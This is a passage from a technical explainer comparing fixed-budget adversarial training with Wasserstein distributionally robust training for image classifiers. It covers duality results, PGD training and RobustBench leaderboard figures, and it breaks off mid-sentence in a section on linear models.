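# Wasserstein distributional robustness and adversarial training with fixed perturbation budgets

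## Robustness for each input and robustness for a distribution

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Many networks do very well on ordinary photographs but mislabel a photograph they had labeled correctly after an attacker makes a small, carefully chosen change to its pixels. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) points out that the change to an image can be too small for a person to see.

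A perturbation changes an input without changing its correct label. A photograph of a dog with slightly shifted pixel values is still a photograph of a dog, so any other label is an error.

The usual defence is to train the network on the worst inputs an attacker could produce, which requires defining what the attacker may do. Researchers mainly use two definitions. Under a fixed budget, the attacker may move each input by up to a distance ε. Under an average budget, ε limits only the average movement over the whole dataset, so the attacker can leave some inputs unchanged and move others a long way.

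The average budget comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of operations research that judges a decision by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions. Two groups brought it to neural networks in 2017. One of them, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, called the existing attacks and defences heuristic and their own approach principled (*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, 2017). Testing that contrast requires exact definitions of both budgets.

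### The two objectives

Write θ for the parameters of the classifier, (x, y) for an input with its correct label, and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on that input. Ordinary training picks θ to make the mean loss over the data distribution P small. Training against a fixed budget solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big].$$

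The inner maximum in this formula is the highest loss at any point within distance ε of a given input. Training averages these maxima over all inputs and chooses θ to make the average small. The norm ‖·‖ defines distance, which for images is usually the largest change to any one pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. In practice the search for the maximum is only approximate, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps that increase the loss. The attacker in this formula handles each input separately, and Staib and Jegelka named it the pointwise adversary in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017).

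Their distributional adversary works on the dataset as a whole. It replaces P by another distribution Q, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The supremum is over all distributions Q within Wasserstein distance ε of P, which form the Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The true P is unknown, so in both formulas we replace it with the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each of the N training examples.

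If two distributions are pictured as heaps of mass, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other. Its definition uses a ground cost, a coupling and an order p.

The ground cost is the price of moving one data point to another place. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write it in the form that most work on classifiers uses:

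$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

The infinite transport cost on label changes restricts the attacker to changing inputs. Without it, the lowest-cost way to raise the loss might be to relabel a dog as a cat and leave the picture unchanged.

A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution π over pairs (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. It works like a shipping plan, recording how much of the mass at each point in P goes to each point in Q. Two distributions usually have many couplings, some with a higher average transport cost than others. If all the mass at each point goes to a single destination, the coupling reduces to a function from points to destinations, called a transport map.

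The order p sets how heavily long journeys count:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance moved under the optimal transport plan, $W_2$ is the root mean square distance, and $W_\infty$ is the largest distance. Suppose a dataset holds two inputs, and the optimal plan moves one by 1 and leaves the other in place. Then $W_1$ is 0.5, $W_2$ is about 0.71 and $W_\infty$ is 1.

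*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two exponents by what they control. The norm inside the ground cost controls how unevenly the attacker may spread a change over the pixels of one image, and p controls how unevenly the attacker may spread changes across images.

### Why the distributional worst case is never milder

When p = ∞, no mass may travel further than ε, so every input again has its own limit. The attacker can do no better than move each input to the worst point within ε of it. Splitting an input's mass between several destinations gains nothing, because no point within reach is worse than that one. The distributional objective is therefore the same as the fixed-budget one, and fixed-budget training is the member of the Wasserstein family with the strictest constraint.

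For finite p, Staib and Jegelka proved that a distributional adversary with budget ε can cause at least as much expected loss as a pointwise adversary with the same budget. To prove this, let T be the transport map that sends each input to the worst point within ε of it. T moves each input by at most ε, so the mean of the p-th powers of the distances moved is at most $ε^p$. The p-th power of the $W_p$ distance is the smallest such mean over all transport plans, and T is one of those plans, so the distribution that T produces lies within $W_p$ distance ε of the original. The distributional adversary can therefore choose this distribution and cause the same expected loss as the pointwise adversary.

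At equal ε, the $W_1$ ball around P contains the $W_2$ ball, which contains the $W_\infty$ ball. The first containment holds because a root mean square is never smaller than a plain average, so any Q within $W_2$ distance ε of P is also within $W_1$ distance ε.

If a classifier's expected loss stays below some level for every distribution in the $W_2$ ball of radius ε, it therefore stays below that level when each input can be perturbed by at most ε. But a classifier that withstands this fixed budget may still do badly when the budget limits only the average perturbation.

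Staib and Jegelka tested whether training against the stronger adversary gives a more robust network. They trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and attacked them with an iterated fixed-budget attack. The network with ordinary training did worst, as expected, but the network trained against that same fixed-budget attack had the lowest error, ahead of the ones trained against a $W_2$ adversary. They suggested that their algorithm might have stopped short of the true distributional worst case, or that the network may have given up some robustness to the pointwise attack to resist the stronger one. The inequality is consistent with both explanations, because it compares two attackers on one fixed classifier and does not determine which classifier training will find.

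The same experiments support the limit p → ∞. The training algorithm keeps a separate budget for each image and allows it to change. As p increased from 2 to 3, 4 and 7, the budgets moved closer to the common value of 0.1, and the networks behaved more like ones trained against a fixed budget.

### Four points and three budgets

A small example shows how much the choice of budget can matter. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies four data points that lie 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0 from its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.5, and a point that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

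Under the fixed budget the points at 0.2 and 0.4 fall and the other two are out of reach. Accuracy drops to 50%.

Under the $W_2$ budget, the mean squared movement is at most 0.25, so the total over four points is at most 1.0. Pushing the two nearest points to the boundary uses 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 of this total. Moving the whole third point there would take 1.0, but only 0.80 is left, so the attacker can move 0.8 of its mass. The classifier then gets 2.8 of the four points wrong, and its accuracy is 30%.

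Under the $W_1$ budget, the mean movement may be at most 0.5, which allows a total of 2.0 across the four points. Moving the three nearest points far enough to be misclassified uses 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.6. The remaining 0.4 is enough to move 0.4/3.0, or about 0.13, of the last point's mass, which leaves accuracy at about 21.7%.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a finite dataset, the attacker's optimal strategy is to start with the points that need the least transport to reach the boundary. The worst-case error is the solution of a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. The bag's capacity is the transport budget, and each error uses up the amount of transport needed to move its point to the boundary.

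A distribution describes how often each input occurs, so the attacker can move 0.8 of the third point by showing its altered version 80% of the time and the original the other 20%. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, construct the worst case this way. Mass with a transport cost below a threshold moves, mass above it stays put, and mass exactly at it moves with a probability chosen to use up the budget. In the $W_2$ case above, the threshold is 1.0, the transport cost of the third point, and the probability is 0.8.

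Splitting has a large effect with four points. If the $W_2$ attacker had to move whole points, accuracy would stay at 50%, the same as under the fixed budget. The effect shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show that when a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one of the N data points, so it is supported on at most N + 1 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

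The comparison looks different at other values of ε:

| ε | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, $W_2$ budget | Accuracy, $W_1$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 21.7% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 17.2% | 5% |

At ε = 0.1, the pointwise adversary cannot cause any errors because even the nearest point is 0.2 from the boundary. The $W_2$ adversary can, because it can use the combined budget of all four points to move the nearest one. A fixed budget for each point therefore prevents errors at small enough radii, whereas an average budget allows some error at any positive radius, provided some point is a finite distance from the boundary.

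Fixed-budget accuracy also ignores how far each point is from an error, except for whether that distance is within ε. If the fourth point moves from 3.0 to 1.1, fixed-budget accuracy at ε = 0.5 stays at 50%, while $W_1$ accuracy falls from 21.7% to about 15.9%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this difference to describe the goal of each kind of training. With a fixed budget, the best classifier has the fewest points closer than ε to an error. With an average budget, the best classifier has the largest average distance to error, measured by the transport cost, over the share of the data closest to an error. That share equals the worst-case error rate.

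Much of the distributional adversary's extra strength comes from the convention of giving both adversaries the same ε. A $W_2$ budget of about 0.22, or a $W_1$ budget of 0.15, would leave this classifier at 50%, exactly as the fixed budget of 0.5 does. Someone who reports that a network is weaker "under the Wasserstein attack at the same ε" is comparing two different kinds of budget, although both are written as ε.

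The other caution is that labels can become wrong when points move far. In the $W_2$ case the third point moves 1.0, twice ε, and in the $W_1$ case a small fraction of the last point's mass moves 3.0, six times ε. Because mass can split, only the limits of the input space bound how far a small enough fraction can move under an average budget. The infinite label cost keeps the label fixed at any distance. This is harmless when each pixel changes by a few grey levels, but a large enough change can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog that is still labelled "cat". A classifier that predicts "dog" is then counted as wrong. Choosing a small enough ε rules this out for every input under a fixed budget, but not under an average budget.

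However, it is hard to say why a real attacker would respect the same limit on every image. Bai and colleagues attribute the distributional adversary's strength to its freedom to vary the size of the perturbation, changing images near the decision boundary only slightly and saving its budget for those further away.

### From a search over distributions to a search per data point

As written, the distributional objective looks hopeless to compute. The Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, and the attacker must find the worst. A duality theorem removes most of that difficulty:

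$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

In words, the worst-case mean loss is the smallest value, over all choices of a single number γ, of the sum of two terms. The first term is γ times the radius, and the second is the mean over inputs of the largest value of the loss minus γ times the transport cost. The radius here is $ε^p$, the budget in units of cost, which Sinha and colleagues write as ρ when the cost is squared distance.

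The number γ penalizes each unit of transport cost, replacing the hard limit on total movement. With γ fixed, the data points no longer share a budget, so the attacker can treat each one separately, finding the point x′ that maximizes the loss minus γ times the transport cost of moving there. Only P appears on the right-hand side, so the search over all distributions becomes one search per data point, plus a search over γ for the value at which the attacker's best choice uses exactly the budget.

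A short argument shows that the left side of the theorem is never larger than the right. For any plan that respects the budget, the average cost is at most $ε^p$, so adding γ times the unused budget to the plan's expected loss cannot lower it for any γ ≥ 0. The resulting sum is at most what the attacker gets by choosing the best destination for each point separately, which gives the inequality. The hard part is proving that the two sides are equal.

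They do in the four-point example. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a $W_2$ budget of 0.25, and γ = 1, the two nearest points yield 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 after subtracting the penalty, which is γ times the squared distance moved. The third yields 1 − 1 = 0, so the attacker is indifferent between moving it and leaving it, which is why that point splits. The penalty for moving the fourth exceeds the gain, so the attacker leaves it in place. The formula gives 0.25 + (0.96 + 0.84)/4 = 0.70, the same 70% error as before. Any other γ gives a larger value.

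Several groups proved the equality within about a year, with increasing generality. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) worked with p = 1 and used a finite sample as the reference distribution. For losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, they reduced the worst case to a finite convex program, often a linear one, that standard software can solve. Blanchet and Murthy allowed almost any reference distribution and a very wide class of costs, because they wanted to apply the result to random processes in insurance. Gao and Kleywegt published independently a few days later, covering every finite order p ≥ 1 and constructing the worst-case distribution explicitly.

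Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) give the shortest proof in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their proof starts from the fact that the worst loss is a concave function of the transport budget. The attacker first makes the changes that raise the loss most per unit of budget, so each further unit adds less. A concave curve is fully described by its tangent lines, and γ is the slope of the tangent at the chosen budget. The duality formula then follows from elementary facts about concave functions of one variable. They also identify the exact condition under which the formula holds, a technical requirement that the attacker's best destinations for the separate points can be combined into one valid transport plan.

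The searches that remain after applying the theorem are still hard. A neural network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The fixed-budget objective also needs one hard search per data point. Sinha and colleagues' training method, WRM, keeps the penalty and fixes γ in advance, so it does not control the exact radius.

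### Inputs that the data do not contain

Wasserstein distance is one of many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. For years the most popular choice in robust optimization was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point. If the new distribution assigns any probability to an input that has zero probability under the data, the divergence is infinite. An attacker confined to a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training set can therefore only reweight the existing examples, making hard ones more common and easy ones rarer. This rules out adversarial examples, which are new inputs that differ slightly from the training images. A Wasserstein ball allows them because Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability mass moves, even when the data assign no probability to the place it moves to.

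Gao and Kleywegt compare Kullback-Leibler divergence with $W_1$ using the grey levels of a picture, which run from 0 to 255. A poor camera records a scene with too little contrast, so dark pixels come out a little lighter and light ones a little darker. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the recorded histogram is 5.05 for the true scene, but only 2.33 for a version so dark that hardly any detail survives. Any Kullback-Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark one. In $W_1$ the true scene is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark version, because its histogram differs from the recorded one by many short shifts, while the dark version's differs by long ones.

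The same property gives the distributional definition a second advantage, which is that it can bound the loss on unseen data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that if the true distribution has a density, a Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample contains it with probability zero, because a density puts no weight on any single point. A Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains it with high probability, and the worst loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. Staib and Jegelka combine this with the containment of the balls. If the true distribution lies within $ε_1$ of the training sample, the worst-case loss at radius $ε_1 + ε_2$ is an upper bound on the expected loss when an attacker moves every new input by up to $ε_2$. Fixed-budget training on the sample does not give this guarantee by itself, and distributional training gives it only if the radius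 is larger than $ε_1$.

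## Adversarial training with a fixed budget for every input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the fixed-budget objective into the training method that most later defences build on. They called their approach principled because the objective specifies in advance every change the network must withstand, whereas many earlier defences targeted particular known attacks. Sinha and colleagues used the same word for the average budget a few months later.

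### One training step

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They set ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale for pixel values and measured distance in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. The attack starts at a random point within that distance of the image x and then repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

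The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves up or down by the full step α. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, no other change of at most α per value raises it more.

The projection then returns the image to the allowed region. In the ℓ∞ norm, it adjusts each value separately. With ε = 8, for example, if a value was 100 in the original image and a step takes it to 109, the projection sets it back to 108. A further clip keeps all values between 0 and 255. For a Euclidean (ℓ2) budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

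During training Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2. Each value can therefore travel 14 levels, almost the full width of its 16-level range. The final point, $x^{adv}$, replaces the original image in an otherwise ordinary weight update over a batch B with learning rate η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i^{adv},y_i).$$

This update treats $x^{adv}$ as a constant, although the point the attack finds depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the maximizing point. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximizer, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues instead relied on observing that the adversarial loss kept falling during training.

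An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The seven attack steps add seven more of each, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

A weaker attack would take less computation, but training on a single step of size ε failed at this budget. The network overfitted to the narrow set of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks failed differently, by predicting the same class for every input, so the researchers used a residual network ten times wider than the standard one. With ordinary training, it reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

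### Measured accuracy as an upper bound

If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. But PGD finds only one point in the allowed region, and the loss there may be below the maximum. If the attack fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist that PGD did not find, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

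Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD misses by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients, but acknowledged that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

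Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the results in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" show this bound falling as the attack gets stronger. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with twenty. These declines are modest, and the method has held up well since, unlike many other defences.

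### Defences that failed and a common test

These defences usually failed because of gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, for instance, produced networks whose loss gradients were close to zero. PGD then had no useful gradient to follow, so accuracy under attack looked high. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by attacking a different loss, computed from the network's scores before they were converted to probabilities.

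*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. One of the techniques used, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defended network normally but replaces the component that masks the gradients with a smooth function when computing them.

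Such attacks take an expert time to design, and each one suits a particular defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It does not use gradients, so masking them does not hinder it.

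Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. They admit only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimization loop at prediction time, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also accept results from attacks designed for a single model, and they rank models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

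Several defences published in 2019 and 2020 are at the bottom of the RobustBench list, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% and clean accuracies around 90%, which shows why a common test was necessary. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It gave a network based on differential equations a robust accuracy of 71.28%, but adversarial examples made for a related model reduced this to 64.20%.

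One entry on the list, a small network, also has a lower bound on its robust accuracy. It is certified robust on 32.24% of test images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The list gives no comparable lower bound for the leading networks.

### TRADES

Training only on attacked images lowers clean accuracy, and the fixed-budget objective offers no way to control how much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues addressed this with TRADES, which they introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split robust error into two parts. The first is the share of inputs that the network already gets wrong. The second is the share it gets right even though the decision boundary passes within ε of them. Their training objective has one term for each part:

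$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta;x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two such lists. The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged images. The second penalizes the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause, whether or not the output was correct. A larger β increases robustness but reduces accuracy on unchanged images, and 6 is a common choice for CIFAR-10. The second term does not use the label y, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

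RobustBench lists 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy for a TRADES network, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for a network of the same architecture trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The TRADES objective accounts for only part of the nine-point gain in robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks overfit late in training, and that stopping plain PGD training early recovers most of the difference. Their RobustBench entry, a network of the same depth but twice the width, has 53.42% robust accuracy.

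### The leaderboard in 2026

The largest gains since then have come from more data and bigger networks. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to generate 50 million extra training images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images and an even larger network, and their model was still first on the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

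Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so puts a different one, MeanSparse, first. MeanSparse modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack using BPDA, below that of the original network. The table gives RobustBench's scores for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The fourth row shows the best model on the list trained without added images.

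| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best known attack | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | none |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |
| Best without added images | 86.10% | 58.09% | none |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million synthetic |
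| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

For ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled to 0–1, Croce and colleagues rank a network by Wang, Pang and colleagues first, with 95.54% clean and 84.97% robust accuracy. It was trained on generated images with the same method. MeanSparse is second, although Bunzel reports an AutoAttack score of 87.28% for it. The ranking uses the strongest known attack, so a stronger attack than AutoAttack has presumably lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy below the leader's here too.

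Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 network on the list with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture, and found that clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points at 8/255 and 3.50 points at the ℓ2 budget. About half of all the matches in the study used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. The averages change little, to 7.92 and 4.04 points, when only exact matches are counted.

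The computation that adversarial training requires is easier to reduce than its loss of clean accuracy. One method, *Adversarial Training for Free!*, uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, and scores 41.47% on RobustBench. Another takes a single attack step from a random starting point and scores 43.21% with a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues used. Both scores are within three points of the 44.04% that seven-step training achieved.

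### Objections to one radius for every image

The definition of robustness does not set the budget at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed perturbations to reflect whether two images look alike, and they described better measures of similarity as important future work. For MNIST they allowed changes of 0.3 of the full pixel range, almost ten times the 8/255 they allowed for CIFAR-10. The only obvious upper limit is half the range, at which an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

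The choice of radius matters because robustness may not extend far beyond the one used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at radii just above 0.3. A leaderboard at one radius therefore cannot show which network would do better at a slightly larger one.

A second objection is that robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. On CIFAR-10, neither the set of perturbations allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 nor the set allowed by an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 contains the other. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on a single value and change it by about 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ limit is 8 levels.

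There are few measurements of the resulting loss. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points over ten CIFAR-10 models. That average deserves little weight, because the paper's table lists a robust accuracy of 64.58% for one of those models, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

Croce and colleagues give a clearer example, using image corruption that no attacker chose. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, however, and adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that benchmark.

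The same radius can be too large for one image and too small for another, and this is the objection most closely related to average budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people classified attacked images. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some images within the 8/255 limit no longer match their original labels. Training on such an image teaches the network the wrong answer. Other images are so far from any other class that their labels would still be correct after much larger changes, but fixed-budget training does not optimize the network to resist changes beyond ε.

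One argument for a fixed budget is that it makes the threat easy to state and check. Anyone with an original image and its altered version can measure whether the change was allowed. Under an average budget, that also depends on what the attacker did to every other image. The fixed limit also made a shared test possible. Without one, researchers spent years publishing defences that soon failed.

*MMA Training* (Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives each image its own radius without using a distributional adversary. For every correctly classified image, the method searches for the nearest point where the network's answer changes and trains on that point, which pushes the decision boundary away. The perturbation is therefore larger for images farther from the boundary, up to a cap. RobustBench lists the network at 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is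 lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but the MMA network is smaller, and a test at one fixed radius does not measure the margins that MMA training enlarges.

### Moving brightness within one image

Another way to address the limits of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is to keep the fixed budget but change the distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures the change to an image by the Wasserstein distance between its original and altered pixels. Readers easily confuse this with Wasserstein distributional robustness because of the name.

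Wong and colleagues treat an image as a distribution of brightness over its pixels. The distance $d_W(x,x')$ between two images is the $W_1$ distance between their distributions, with the distance between pixels as the ground cost. The attacker may choose any $x'$ with $d_W(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. Shifting an image one pixel to the right is a small change in $d_W$, though it can change individual pixel values by the maximum amount. Making a black-and-white image slightly greyer is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm but can be a large one in $d_W$, because brightness has to move across the image.

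Wong and colleagues' adversary moves brightness between the pixels of one photograph, whereas the distributional adversary moves probability between photographs. Every photograph has the same limit ε, so the method is fixed-budget training with an unusual distance. In distributional terms, it imposes a $W_\infty$ constraint with $d_W$ as the ground cost. Wong and colleagues draw the same contrast with Sinha and colleagues, who perturb the data distribution.

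PGD needs a projection after every step, and projecting onto this region exactly is slow. Wong and colleagues instead solve an approximate problem with an added entropy term and let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, their attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the same kind of attack produced a network with 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack at that radius. The accuracy of a network with certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations fell only from 66% to 61%, so in this case some robustness carried over from ℓ∞ to Wasserstein perturbations.

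In *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) found two mistakes in this set-up. The first was that the definition rescales every image to the same total brightness before measuring the distance, so dimming an image doesn't change the measured distance. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set at a distance of zero. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to keep the original's total brightness and all its pixel values to stay in the valid range.

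The second mistake was in the attack, which clipped invalid pixel values after the projection. Clipping can push an image back outside the allowed region. This rarely mattered in the original attack, which often used less than half its budget, but it made stronger attacks exceed their budgets by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues built the pixel limits into the projection.

Hu and colleagues then strengthened the attack by taking larger steps and following the gradient instead of only its sign. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 82% accuracy under the old attack but only 20% under the new one. The radius was 100 divided by the number of pixels, or about 0.1 for a 32 × 32 image. Most of the network's apparent robustness had come from the old attack's weak search. A network that Hu and colleagues trained against the new attack kept 52% accuracy at the same radius.

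In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) traced part of the weakness to the approximate projection. In a test with two random vectors, the projection should have returned a point at distance 0.5, but it returned points at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With an exact projection, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, compared with 65.6% under the earlier attack.

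Wong and colleagues had hoped that this distance would capture everyday changes such as shifts and rotations better than ℓ∞ does. Hu and colleagues tested this on their own CIFAR-10 network and found little benefit except on blurred images. Their network scored 81.7% on images shifted by 20%, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary network. With a three-pixel blur, it scored 69.5%, compared with 35.1% for the ordinary network.

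## Linear models, where both worst cases can be written down

For a linear model, each adversary can find the worst case with a short calculation instead of the search that a neural network requires, so the two budgets can be compared exactly.

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum θᵀx of the features x. The residual r = y − θᵀx is the prediction error, and the loss is r². As before, the attacker can move the features but not y.

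### Squared loss

Moving x by at most ε changes the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖\*, where

$$\|\theta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\theta^\top v$$

is the dual of the norm that measures distance. It is the largest change in the prediction per unit of movement. With Euclidean distance, the best direction is that of θ itself, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of θ. With ℓ∞ distance, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The dual norm is then the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For θ = (3, −4) these two dual norms are 5 and 7.

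A pointwise adversary pushes each prediction as far from y as the budget allows, so every residual grows in size by ε‖θ‖\*. The worst-case loss over N examples is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

A $W_2$ adversary can choose a different distance t for each piece of mass, as long as the root mean square of these distances is at most ε. A piece that starts at example i then has a loss of at most (|rᵢ| + t‖θ‖\*)². By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. Writing R for the root mean square of the residuals, no plan can therefore push the mean loss above

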